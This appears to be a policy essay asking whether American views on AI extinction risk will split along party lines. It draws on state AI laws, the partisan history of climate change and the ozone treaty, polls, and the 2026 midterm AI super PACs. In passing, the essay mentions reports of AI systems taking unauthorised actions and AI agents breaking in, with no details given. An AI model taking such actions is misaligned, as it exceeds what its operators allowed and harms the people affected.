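| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Most of the other Republicans preferred less formal oversight, and 8% would have left regulation to the industry. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to want the government to build its own AI capacity and expertise.

The sample had only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a party gap of less than about 18 points would usually not be statistically significant. The survey therefore can't show that the parties agreed about when to start regulating, only that they probably weren't very far apart. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is large enough to take seriously. But the legislators who answered an email about AI may be more interested in the subject than the 98% who didn't.

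### What can set the parties against each other

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a partisan fight over a new issue. The table gives examples from their research.

| Trigger | More acceptable to both parties | More likely to divide them |
|---|---|---|
| How people define the problem | Something new, such as software nobody can inspect | An existing dispute, such as racial discrimination |
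| What remedy they propose | Telling people about AI and asking for consent | Formal regulation or a larger government |
| Who takes part | Academics, or established businesses that AI threatens | Businesses on one side and civil rights groups on the other |
| Which policy area it belongs to | Government use of technology | Insurance or criminal justice |

The last trigger concerns the policy subsystem, political scientists' term for the politicians, officials, lobbyists and familiar arguments that surround a topic. AI doesn't clearly belong to any one subsystem, so a bill's supporters have some choice about which one to use. If they expect to lose an argument about criminal justice, they can present the bill as one about government use of technology. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping".

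### Four laws in three states

The researchers also used votes, hearings and debates to follow four AI bills that became law between 2019 and 2022. The first, in Idaho, dealt with algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Its Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, originally wanted proof that these tools were free from bias. One legislator denied that the tools were biased. A representative of the state's defence lawyers said that the real unfairness was in the existing bail system, which the algorithms might help replace.

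Chaney and his allies then argued instead that, whether or not the algorithms were biased, nobody could see how much weight they gave each fact about a defendant. The bill narrowly passed its committee, and Chaney agreed to amend it. The final version, which passed unanimously, dropped the requirement about bias but opened the tools to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurance companies, also played a central role in drafting Idaho's law. These companies lose customers when courts release people without bail, so they had a reason to want limits on the algorithms. Republicans who usually listen to industry could therefore do so by voting for regulation.

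Illinois passed a law in 2019 that required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Both parties supported it. Two years later, legislators considered an amendment for employers that relied only on AI to decide whom to interview in person. These employers would have to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and the people they hired. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and one Republican defended it as just "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

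The earlier agreement in Illinois may have been shallow. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that Democrats accepted a weak rule as a first step, while some Republicans may have accepted it to prevent a stronger one. Passing a law like this easily doesn't necessarily make it easier to pass the next one.

The sharpest contrast is Colorado, which passed a law in 2021 requiring insurers to test their use of AI for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote split along party lines.

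A year later, Colorado restricted facial recognition in schools and policing. The law paused new purchases and set up a group to work out longer-term rules. Six academics supported it, and the only two witnesses against it came from a security trade group and Clearview AI, which makes facial-recognition software. The police were divided, with the police chiefs' association in favour of a pause. This time some Republicans voted for the bill, including some who had spoken strongly against the insurance law.

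Lighter rules can't explain why the second Colorado law did better, because it was the stricter of the two. Jacobson and colleagues credit the academics, the divided users and the inclusion of schools, which made the debate less about crime. A simpler explanation is that the facial-recognition law restricted the government, which many Republicans distrust, while the insurance law restricted private companies. Idaho's law also concerned government use of AI. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations.

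The researchers studied only bills that passed, so they may have missed the worst partisan fights, in which one party blocked a bill. The bills also date from a time when lobbying by AI developers was less organised. None of them concerned human extinction, so applying the four triggers to existential risk takes some guesswork.

### What this predicts for warnings about extinction

Loss of control over AI looks like an issue both parties could work on together, because it is fairly new and they haven't spent decades arguing about it. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, in which 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported not building AI until it is controllable. In each party, 72% wanted mandatory safety tests before release.

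Another poll found that Democrats and Republicans disagreed slightly more about regulating AI than about its danger. According to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought that AI would threaten the future of humanity, while 66% and 54% wanted strict government regulation. But being new doesn't keep an issue nonpartisan for long. In YouGov's polls, liberals have become much more worried about AI ending humanity since 2023, while conservatives have not.

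More ambitious remedies are more likely to divide the parties. The treaty that MIRI wants would need inspectors, strong governments and cooperation with China. Republican legislators in the survey were less willing than Democrats to seek advice from international bodies. If Campbell and Kay are right, some Republicans who hear about the danger and the treaty together will reject the treaty and start to doubt the danger. Democrats could react the same way if the remedy were to put the military in charge of AI.

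Advocates could therefore offer remedies that don't require a large new agency, such as making companies pay for the harm their systems cause. In the poll by Toscano and Stone, 69% of voters supported major penalties for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support for such penalties tended to be slightly higher in the Republican states they surveyed. Although the threat of a fine might make a company more careful, a remedy that both parties like may do little about extinction, because nobody could collect the fine after an AI takeover.

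Choosing the right speaker could also help. Legislators in both parties ranked academics second among seven groups to listen to on AI's ethical and social effects, so Hinton and Bengio are probably better messengers than a civil rights group or a technology executive. An ally like Idaho's bail industry will be harder to find, because extinction threatens every business equally and gives none a special reason to lobby to prevent it.

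Choosing a policy area likely to meet less opposition also has drawbacks. Presenting AI as a national security issue might interest Republicans, but it could also strengthen the desire to build it first. Presenting it as a racial justice issue would probably divide the parties, as the insurance bill did. Child safety looks easier, since about 80% of voters in Toscano and Stone's survey wanted AI companies to be liable for harm to children. But a child safety law may not cover the most dangerous systems.

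A strong party cue could outweigh much of this careful presentation. Voters can't easily judge whether a future AI might escape human control, so many will rely on people they trust. Cues should matter most for technical rules few people have heard of, and less for the wish to keep AI under control, which most people already have. Democrats and Republicans could therefore keep agreeing that AI is dangerous while opposing each other on most bills meant to make it safer.

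## Is climate change the right warning?

Democrats and Republicans came to disagree about the danger of climate change as well as the remedy. People who fear the same for AI, such as De Simone at PauseAI US, treat this history as a warning, but the lesson depends on why the parties split. If environmentalists chose the wrong allies, AI safety advocates can choose better ones, but if the parties split because environmentalists threatened a rich industry, AI safety advocates may not be able to avoid a similar split.

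In a study of the case and its lessons for AI safety, Jeffrey Heninger blames the choice of allies. He wrote it for AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term future of AI.

### When both parties were green

In the 1970s, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to tell the General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll, that the government spent too little on the environment. According to AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, support then grew in both parties, but faster among Republicans, and the gap closed by the end of the 1980s. In 1990, more than 70% of each party wanted more spending. Republican support fell steeply over the next two decades, while Democratic support hardly changed.

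By 2023, climate change divided the parties more than almost any other issue. Pew asked Americans which of 21 goals should be a top priority for the president and Congress. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 47 points on protecting the environment and 46 on climate change, about ten points wider than on any other goal.

Heninger thinks climate change didn't have to become a partisan issue in the United States, because in many other places it didn't. In 2021 Pew asked people in 17 rich economies whether they would change how they lived and worked to limit climate change. In seven of them, the left and right gave much the same answers. The gap between left and right in the United States was almost twice as large as any other. French and South Korean voters report about as much party conflict as Americans do, but they hardly divide over the environment.

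### The wrong friends and the wrong bills

Ronald Reagan wanted less regulation, but he backed an international treaty to protect the ozone layer. His administration also helped set up the UN's panel of climate scientists. In 1992 the Senate approved a UN convention on climate change so easily that nobody asked for a recorded vote. AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* uses these examples to argue that a belief in small government doesn't by itself turn a party against environmentalists.

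In Heninger's account, the trouble began with friendships in Congress. Al Gore, who had studied under one of the first scientists to work on global warming, led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. After the heat and drought of 1988, environmental groups took up climate change as a cause that could unite people who cared about forests, air pollution or energy. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator, said they should "try to ride the global warming issue" because saving energy would be right even if the theory was wrong. This early version of the coalition strategy gave opponents a reason to call the alarm a pretext.

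In 1992 the Sierra Club and other groups that had mostly stayed out of party politics endorsed Bill Clinton and Al Gore. The new administration proposed an energy tax that covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, although they emit almost no carbon dioxide. Industries asked for exemptions, and each exemption encouraged other industries to ask. The tax failed, and members of Congress who had supported it suffered in the 1994 elections, when Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years.

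The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 went no better. That July the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that limited emissions in rich countries but not in developing ones. In December Gore flew to Japan to rescue the negotiations. They produced such a treaty, and Clinton never submitted it to the Senate. Pollsters who questioned Americans before and after that autumn's debate found that overall opinion had not moved, but that strong Democrats had shifted towards the administration's policy and strong Republicans away from it.

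Heninger mainly criticizes environmentalists for never seriously looking for a Republican counterpart to Gore while they still could have found one. Until about 1996, most conservative think tanks had no public position on climate change.

### What the split cost, and what Heninger advises

Heninger found no sign that the party fight made environmentalism more popular, a gain that might have justified it. Overall support was flat or falling as the gap between the parties widened, even though journalists like a contest. Congress also passed fewer major environmental laws than it had between the 1960s and 1980s. The Senate unanimously approved four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but failed to ratify four that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Presidents kept reversing each other's decisions too. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement, Trump left it and Biden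 rejoined.

Later events fit this pattern. Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history in 2022, and Republicans ended many of its tax credits in 2025, each time without a single vote from the other party. The number of environmental laws passed is weaker evidence, because Congress wrote many in the 1970s when hardly any existed, and it has since found it harder to pass major laws on most subjects.

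Heninger advises activists to build relationships in both parties, including with congressional staff and think-tank analysts, and to keep trying after a partisan split begins, because it can always widen. He says they should stay out of unrelated disputes and avoid proposing badly designed bills that will lose. He also favours being honest about uncertainty and campaigning locally, where people from different parties find it easier to work together.

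Most of this advice is sensible and easy to follow. The advice about bad bills is harder, because a bill often looks foolish only after it has failed. The House of Representatives passed the energy tax by 219 votes to 213, so its supporters had reason to think it had a chance.

### A critic's objections

One critic wrote a mock peer review of Heninger's report and would have rejected it. The critic agreed with Heninger about when the parties split, but thought he had reached his explanation by ruling out the others he could think of. That method works only if he had thought of every possible explanation.

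The critic also found little in the report about environmentalists themselves. Gore and Clinton, politicians with their own aims, made most of the damaging decisions. Heninger offers little evidence that environmental groups dealt only with Democrats, or that many Republicans would have welcomed them. This criticism seems largely right. Heninger can point to Republicans such as John McCain, who co-sponsored a bill to cap emissions in the 2000s, but a willing senator is much easier to find than someone like Gore, a future vice president who had cared about climate change since college.

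We also don't know what would have happened without Gore. The critic suggests that neither party might have taken serious action on the climate. Gore lost the presidency in 2000 by 537 votes in Florida, and if he had won, people might now cite the alliance as a model.

The critic thinks the parties split because environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had opposite interests and were both powerful enough to find a party to represent them. The fight came in the 1990s because that was when governments first considered policies that would seriously hurt the companies. This would explain why Gore's hearings in the 1980s didn't divide the parties, since only research money was at stake.

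The historian Spencer Weart similarly argues that both nuclear weapons and climate change divided left from right once the debate turned to government policy, especially the regulation of a major industry. But he describes the Reagan years as less friendly than Heninger does. In 1983 the administration attacked a report from its own Environmental Protection Agency that predicted dangerous warming.

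Heninger's best evidence, the comparison with other countries, may also support the critic. Six of the seven places without a gap (France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore) have almost no oil or gas of their own, so they have no large domestic industry to defend. The seventh is Britain, where only a handful of MPs opposed the Climate Change Act in 2008. In October 2025 the Conservative Party promised to repeal it. By then Britain's emissions were about half their 1990 level, so even a cross-party agreement that doesn't last can achieve a lot.

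### Think tanks or Democrats?

Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 and spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations. Conservative think tanks supplied many of the arguments. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation* cites a count in which 130 of 141 books promoting scepticism about environmental problems, published between 1972 and 2005, had links to such think tanks.

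In *Defeating Kyoto*, McCright and Dunlap (2003) traced how this campaign reached Congress. They examined every major congressional hearing on global warming between 1990 and 1997, and 14 think tanks that together produced or circulated 224 documents on the subject in those years. In 1992, natural scientists with no ties to industry, government management or campaign groups gave 34 of the 71 testimonies. In 1997, such scientists gave one of 26, while industry representatives and their allies gave 14. Republicans had won control of Congress in between, which let them choose the witnesses.

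Newspapers also came to cite a few sceptics about as often as the leading climate scientists. In 1990, 33 articles in seven large papers cited at least one of five leading climate scientists, and ten cited at least one of five prominent sceptics. By 1996 and 1997 the two groups appeared about equally often, although these are small numbers.

Yet McCright and Dunlap concede that the campaign did little to change what the public believed. In 1998 a strong majority of Americans still wanted the Senate to ratify Kyoto.

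Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, studied what changed Republican voters' minds about climate change. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014, and used software to track what politicians and others said about the climate in the news. Scepticism among Republicans tended to follow messages from Democratic leaders. In an experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans became more sceptical after reading that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science. When a party's leaders endorse a position, they can turn the other party's voters against it as well as win over their own.

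The two researchers give a plainer account in the Breakthrough Institute's *Unbalanced*. Climate deniers never appeared in more than a quarter of news articles on climate change, even in the conservative outlets the researchers studied. Democratic politicians at times appeared in more than half, and at least 90% of their messages supported climate science or action. Republican leaders appeared much less often after 2001 and for years sent mixed signals. A Republican following the news would therefore have learned mainly that Democrats cared about the climate.

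The polls alone can't prove that Democrats caused the backlash. Democratic leaders speak up most when a climate bill or treaty is under discussion, so Republicans may have been reacting to the policy. The experiment is better evidence of cause, but its participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and may not be typical voters.

Other research also points to politicians. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news were more sceptical about climate change, but no more sceptical about evolution. A general distrust of science would not easily explain that difference. American University's *Up and Down With… Polarisation?* describes a study of Congress and of news coverage in four swing states between 2013 and 2017, which found that the divide over climate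 widened and narrowed mostly with domestic political events. This suggests that leaders encouraged the divide when it suited them.

The industry and the Democrats probably both contributed. Think tanks and companies gave Republican politicians arguments and a reason to use them, which blocked laws in the 1990s while the public still mostly agreed about climate change. Voters divided later, as it became an issue that Democrats talked about on the news. The industry's role is more worrying for AI safety advocates, because an industry can stop a law without first winning over the public.

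### What *An Inconvenient Truth* changed

Some people blame Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) almost entirely for turning Republicans against climate science. The film drew attention, and according to the Breakthrough Institute article, Gore featured in nearly a quarter of network television reports on climate change in 2007, and in more than half of those on Fox News. About 75% of Republicans had an unfavourable opinion of him at the time. The film inspired many new activists, but Heninger found that it did not change public opinion overall, and the gap between the parties continued to grow.

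It can't have started the split, which was already visible in polls on environmental spending in the 1990s. It also didn't immediately turn Republican leaders against cutting emissions, since the party nominated McCain for president in 2008 while he was promising to cap them. Republican messages in the news became markedly more hostile only under Barack Obama, with the rise of the anti-government Tea Party movement.

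Heninger suggests that Gore could have limited the damage by working with a prominent Republican. Gore's campaign group tried something close to this in 2008, when it paid for a television advertisement in which the Republican Newt Gingrich and the Democratic House Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, agreed that the country must act on climate change. In 2011, while running for president, Gingrich called the advertisement one of the dumbest things he had done in years. Working with a Republican is of limited use if his own voters punish him for it. Finding one earlier might have worked better, but so might a film presented by someone who had never run for office.

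### Why the ozone layer went differently

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Many Americans had already stopped buying aerosol sprays by 1978, when the government banned most uses of CFCs in them. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit the gases, and the US Senate approved it 83 to 0.

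Public alarm therefore came first and lasted for years without dividing the parties. This is evidence against the view that publicity alone made climate change partisan.

Some conservatives did ridicule the scientists. Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012) reports that, in the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view, Reagan ignored these conservatives because preventing skin cancer was enough to justify the cost. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008) argues that the two treaties fared differently because American leaders expected the country to gain from Montreal and lose from Kyoto. By official estimates, the United States would have benefited from cutting CFCs even if it had acted alone, but most of the benefit from cutting its greenhouse gas emissions would have gone to other countries and later generations.

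Magraw (2008) replied that Sunstein underrated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much more people would have to change. Ben Lieberman of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigned against Kyoto, made a similar point in *Doomsday Déjà vu*. He noted that Montreal dealt largely with one class of chemicals, and Kyoto largely with carbon dioxide, which all burning of fossil fuels produces.

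Those chemicals also came from only a few companies, which could sell something else instead. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, resisted controls for years. In 1986 it began supporting international limits, expecting to profit from the replacements. Oil companies had no comparable replacement for oil.

Even the ozone treaty later came under partisan attack. McCright and Dunlap describe how, after the 1994 elections, House Republicans questioned the science of ozone loss at a hearing and introduced bills to stop the CFC phase-out. The phase-out went ahead, which suggests that a law is more likely to survive such attacks if it passes before the parties divide and if the industry is already adapting to it.

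The best evidence that industry's interests matter is a Senate vote in 2022, long after climate change had become partisan. The Senate voted 69–27 to join an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that cuts hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that strongly warm the climate. Twenty-one Republicans voted in favour. American chemical companies supported the amendment because they made the substitutes.

### Which case AI resembles

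Advanced AI has something in common with both problems.

| | Ozone | Climate | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to change | A few chemical companies and their customers | Almost everyone who uses fuel | A few developers and the companies that supply their chips |
| Substitutes | Available within years at modest cost | Expensive in the 1990s, much cheaper now | Weaker AI can do many jobs, but it isn't what the leading developers want to build |
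| Visible harm | A hole over Antarctica, a risk of skin cancer | Gradual warming, and disasters that also have other causes | Deaths after chatbot conversations, break-ins by AI agents, but no takeover |
| Gain for a country that acts alone | Large, by official American estimates | Small | Uncertain, since a rival may carry on |

The most encouraging similarity to ozone is that only a small number of companies are involved, so limiting the most advanced AI systems would require little of ordinary voters. The most discouraging difference is that DuPont could sell a replacement for CFCs, while an AI company that paused would have nothing to sell in place of the systems it didn't build. If a way of making AI safe also made it more useful, companies might adopt it with little resistance.

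AI companies also have less reason than oil companies to align with one party. Oil and coal support many jobs in states that vote Republican, which helped turn a conflict between economic interests into a partisan one. The leading AI developers employ relatively few people, mostly in and around heavily Democratic San Francisco, while their data centres are spread across the country. The industry and its opponents can each give money to both parties.

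Kyoto suggests a danger other than party division, since the Senate voted unanimously against its terms. One of the resolution's two main sponsors, Robert Byrd, was a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and senators of both parties objected that China would face no limits. An AI treaty that didn't bind China would probably fail in the same way, even if advocates had carefully courted both parties.

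Some critics of the comparison doubt that polarisation did much harm even to climate policy. They argue that most countries accept the problem and that practical obstacles have mattered more than American party politics. American emissions have fallen by roughly a fifth since 2005, largely because power stations switched from coal to gas and renewables. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s. Texas, which Republicans have governed throughout this period, produces more wind power than any other state. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme expected about 2.8 degrees of warming this century under existing policies, compared with nearly 4 degrees when governments adopted the Paris agreement ten years earlier.

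That is real progress, though 2.8 degrees would still do enormous damage, and an earlier American law might have prevented some of that damage. Much of the progress came from outside the United States. German subsidies created a market for solar panels, and Chinese factories made them cheap. The United States produces only about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, so other countries could do a lot while Congress argued. They can do much less about AI, because most of the leading developers are American.

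Clean energy also allowed progress on climate change even while Congress was deadlocked, because people bought it once it was cheap, whatever their politics. Falling prices make the problem harder with AI, since cheaper computing makes a dangerous system easier to build. After a twenty-year deadlock, there would be many more companies and countries to restrain.

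## Has AI risk become a partisan issue in the United States?

American voters have not divided over AI as they did over climate change, but there are signs that they might. Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI in general, and politicians in each party disagree among themselves about how far to regulate it. But liberals are now much more afraid than conservatives that AI will end humanity, and the best-known candidates who campaigned for strict rules in 2026 were Democrats.

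### Republicans used to worry more

In 2021 and 2023, Pew found that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By 2025 the gap had disappeared. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

The parties seem to have converged partly because Republicans became less concerned. Pew found that 52% of all Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, so a 15-point gap between the parties implies roughly 60% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats. If so, Republican concern fell by about ten points over the next two years, while Democratic concern rose by about six.

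One likely reason is that Trump replaced Biden in between. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, and in the 2025 survey 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats may also have come to view AI less favorably because several technology executives had sided with Trump. If the change of president is the main cause, Republican worry should rise again under the next Democratic president.

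YouGov's polls on extinction show a similar shift. Liberals were slightly less likely than conservatives to worry in 2023, and they are now 17 points more likely. The near-equal figures that Pew found in 2025 could therefore reflect a point when Democrats were overtaking Republicans in concern, and Democrats may already be pulling ahead.

The gap between the parties depends a good deal on what pollsters ask.

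| Subject | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| General worry | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew, 2025) | 51% | 50% |
| Regulation | Nobody should build AI until it is controllable (AI Policy Institute) | 84% | 83% |
| Regulation | The government should regulate AI strictly (poll in the Cobb County Courier) | 66% | 54% |
| Trust | The United States can regulate AI effectively (Pew, 2025) | 36% | 54% |
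| Extinction | AI will threaten the future of humanity (poll in the Cobb County Courier) | 60% | 53% |
| Extinction | Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |

The YouGov gap looks larger partly because it compares liberals with conservatives. Both parties also contain many moderates, who would probably narrow the difference.

Other polls from 2026 make a deep partisan split unlikely. In the AP-NORC survey from September, majorities of both parties thought AI was developing too fast. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards. Republicans are a little under a third of American adults, so even if the 14% who didn't support the standards were all Republicans, about half of Republicans would still have supported them.

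### Few people vote on it, and neither party clearly owns it

Hardly anyone names AI as the main reason for their vote. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites an October poll by The New York Times and Siena that let people name any issue, in which fewer than 0.5% chose AI or data centres as the most important. Voters with such loosely held opinions could still change them once their party's leaders take a clear side.

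Some Democrats hope to make AI their party's issue. In surveys in four competitive House districts, voters trusted Democrats over Republicans by seven to ten points to hold AI executives accountable (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). National polls had found people unsure which party to trust on AI.

These surveys are weak evidence of a national change. A Democratic group commissioned them before running ads in the same districts, and the question suited Democrats, who are already seen as tougher on large companies. Republicans might well have led if the surveys had asked which party would keep the United States ahead of China in AI.

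### Each party disagrees with itself

Republican leaders have done more than Democratic ones to block AI regulation. Their 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI passed the House as part of a budget bill, but 99 senators, including its chief Senate sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. Tech Brew describes a growing split between the party's populists and its allies in Silicon Valley. The populists often distrust technology companies and worry about children using chatbots, while the Silicon Valley allies mostly want fewer rules.

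Democrats also disagree about Silicon Valley. Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026) notes that some of the party's largest donors have funded super PACs that want lighter rules. By contrast, Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race in November, wants a new cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence.

Winning may make these disagreements harder to hide. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to fracture because many different kinds of Democrats won, and they agree on little about what to do. Before the election they could all criticise the AI companies, but now they have to write a bill.

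### What Trump has said

Trump's public position changed during the autumn of 2026, though more on the danger of AI than on what to do about it. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported. Less than three weeks later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting it commissioned a report on AI's risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity and on the risk of losing control of models, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

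In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

Republican voters have therefore received a confusing cue from Trump, who within a month dismissed the danger and then set up a task force to study it. This may partly explain why so many Republicans still worry about AI, although they worried before he said much about it. His later remarks make it easier for Republicans to admit that AI is dangerous, but they don't encourage those who want to vote for a strict law.

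It is hard to know why he changed his tone. Jacob Coxon's resignation, the approaching election and reports of AI systems taking unauthorised actions all came at about the same time. He may also have learned something from his own officials.

### Who paid for the campaigns

Four networks of super PACs and allied groups did the most to make AI a campaign issue in 2026, though the two richest mostly avoided mentioning AI in their ads.

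| Network | Founders or main backers | What it wants | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Light national rules that override state laws | Helped to defeat Alex Bores in a New York primary; lost its largest general-election bet, in South Carolina |
| Public First | Anthropic, through an affiliated non-profit; Dario Amodei | Stronger safeguards | Spent about $15 million on Bores, who lost; opposed a Colorado Republican, who also lost |
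| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers, unions and parents | Stronger rules and less industry influence | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Rob Flaherty, a former Biden aide, and Karthik Ganapathy, a former Sanders aide | Regulation of AI and data centres, as a winning issue for Democrats | All six of its targets lost |

Groups that wanted stricter rules outspent the industry's side in these races. Gage puts their spending for or against candidates at $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million by Leading the Future and its allies. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, uses a different tracker and gives a slightly higher combined total of $79 million across 68 seats. These totals leave out other costs, such as salaries and advertising that doesn't support or oppose a candidate.

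Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies that had helped unseat the Ohio senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. The method relies on scaring other politicians, many of whom may avoid the subject after seeing a critic of the industry lose after millions of dollars in hostile advertising. The super PAC then doesn't have to spend anything to defeat them.

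Public First copied part of this structure to push for the opposite policy. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group's non-profit is tied to one PAC that supports Republicans, another that supports Democrats and a third that supports both. Anthropic gave the non-profit an initial $20 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. This condition still leaves the non-profit free to spend other donors' money on campaigns.

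The other two groups are newer and smaller. Guardrails Alliance launched in June 2026 with $5 million, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026). Tomorrow Together launched in September and spent $4 million against four House Republicans. It spent another $2.5 million against senators in Ohio and Kansas, according to Gold's *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (2026).

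### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest between the two largest networks was a Democratic primary. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, was running for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money may have helped defeat a critic without electing someone friendlier to the industry.

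Still, other politicians could have drawn a lesson from it, because a legislator who had written an AI safety law had attracted millions of dollars in attacks and lost. Fairshake's method relies on people seeing such defeats, but it also needs donors who will keep giving. By October, Leading the Future had reported no new donations for a quarter. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after pressure from technology workers. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

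The big networks became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the networks had realised how much people disliked AI. The networks may also have preferred safe seats because donating to a sure winner buys some goodwill at little risk.

Spending on safe seats makes a super PAC look more powerful than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, which boasted of winning about 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

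### Ads that hardly mentioned AI

Public First and Leading the Future spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their television and online ads largely avoided AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Voters probably learned little from most of this spending about where the parties stood on AI.

The ads appealed to party loyalty instead. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), by the investigative group Bellingcat, describes an ad by Leading the Future's Democratic arm that praised a Utah candidate for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement. Another AI-funded ad praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Such ads may make voters dislike the other party more, but voters couldn't learn from them which party wanted to regulate AI.

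Tomorrow Together, by contrast, ran ads attacking Republicans for trying to block state AI laws. The ads linked their votes to chatbots that might "groom" children, to job losses and to "the end of the world". This was a little unfair, because the four House members had voted for an enormous budget bill in which the AI clause was a small part. But a voter who saw the ads would have learned that Republicans were on the industry's side.

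A conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, gave voters the opposite cue. In Kansas it paid for an ad that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". AI groups spent only $81,000 supporting the Republican there, who lost. If both kinds of ad become common by the 2028 presidential election, voters could quickly learn which side of the AI debate their party is on.

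### Why a Democratic landslide makes the results hard to read

Democrats did so well in the November election that almost anyone who had attacked Republicans in close races could claim success. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the morning after the election that the party might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 of the 435 House seats. By some measures, this was the party's best result since the Watergate scandal of the 1970s.

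Tomorrow Together's perfect record is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Suppose each of its six targets had an 85% chance of losing in such a year, whatever the group did. If the races were independent, there would be about a 38% chance that all six lost. The actual chance would be higher, because a national swing affects every race at once. A group that ran ads on an unrelated issue against the same six Republicans might have had the same record.

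The Ohio race shows how many other factors were involved. Tomorrow Together attacked the Republican senator Jon Husted, who lost to former senator Sherrod Brown. But crypto groups had spent more than $64 million to stop Brown. Flaherty described his group's campaign as "as much an experiment as it is an ad buy", but it covered only six races, all hand-picked, which makes it a poor experiment.

The industry's defeats are hard to interpret for the same reason. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's allies spent between $4 million and $5 million on Darline Graham, whose Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost, but Democrats also won in Texas and Kansas, and wealthy donors lost in many races. Gioino (2026), in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*, reports that Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas and that two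 billionaires lost races of their own.

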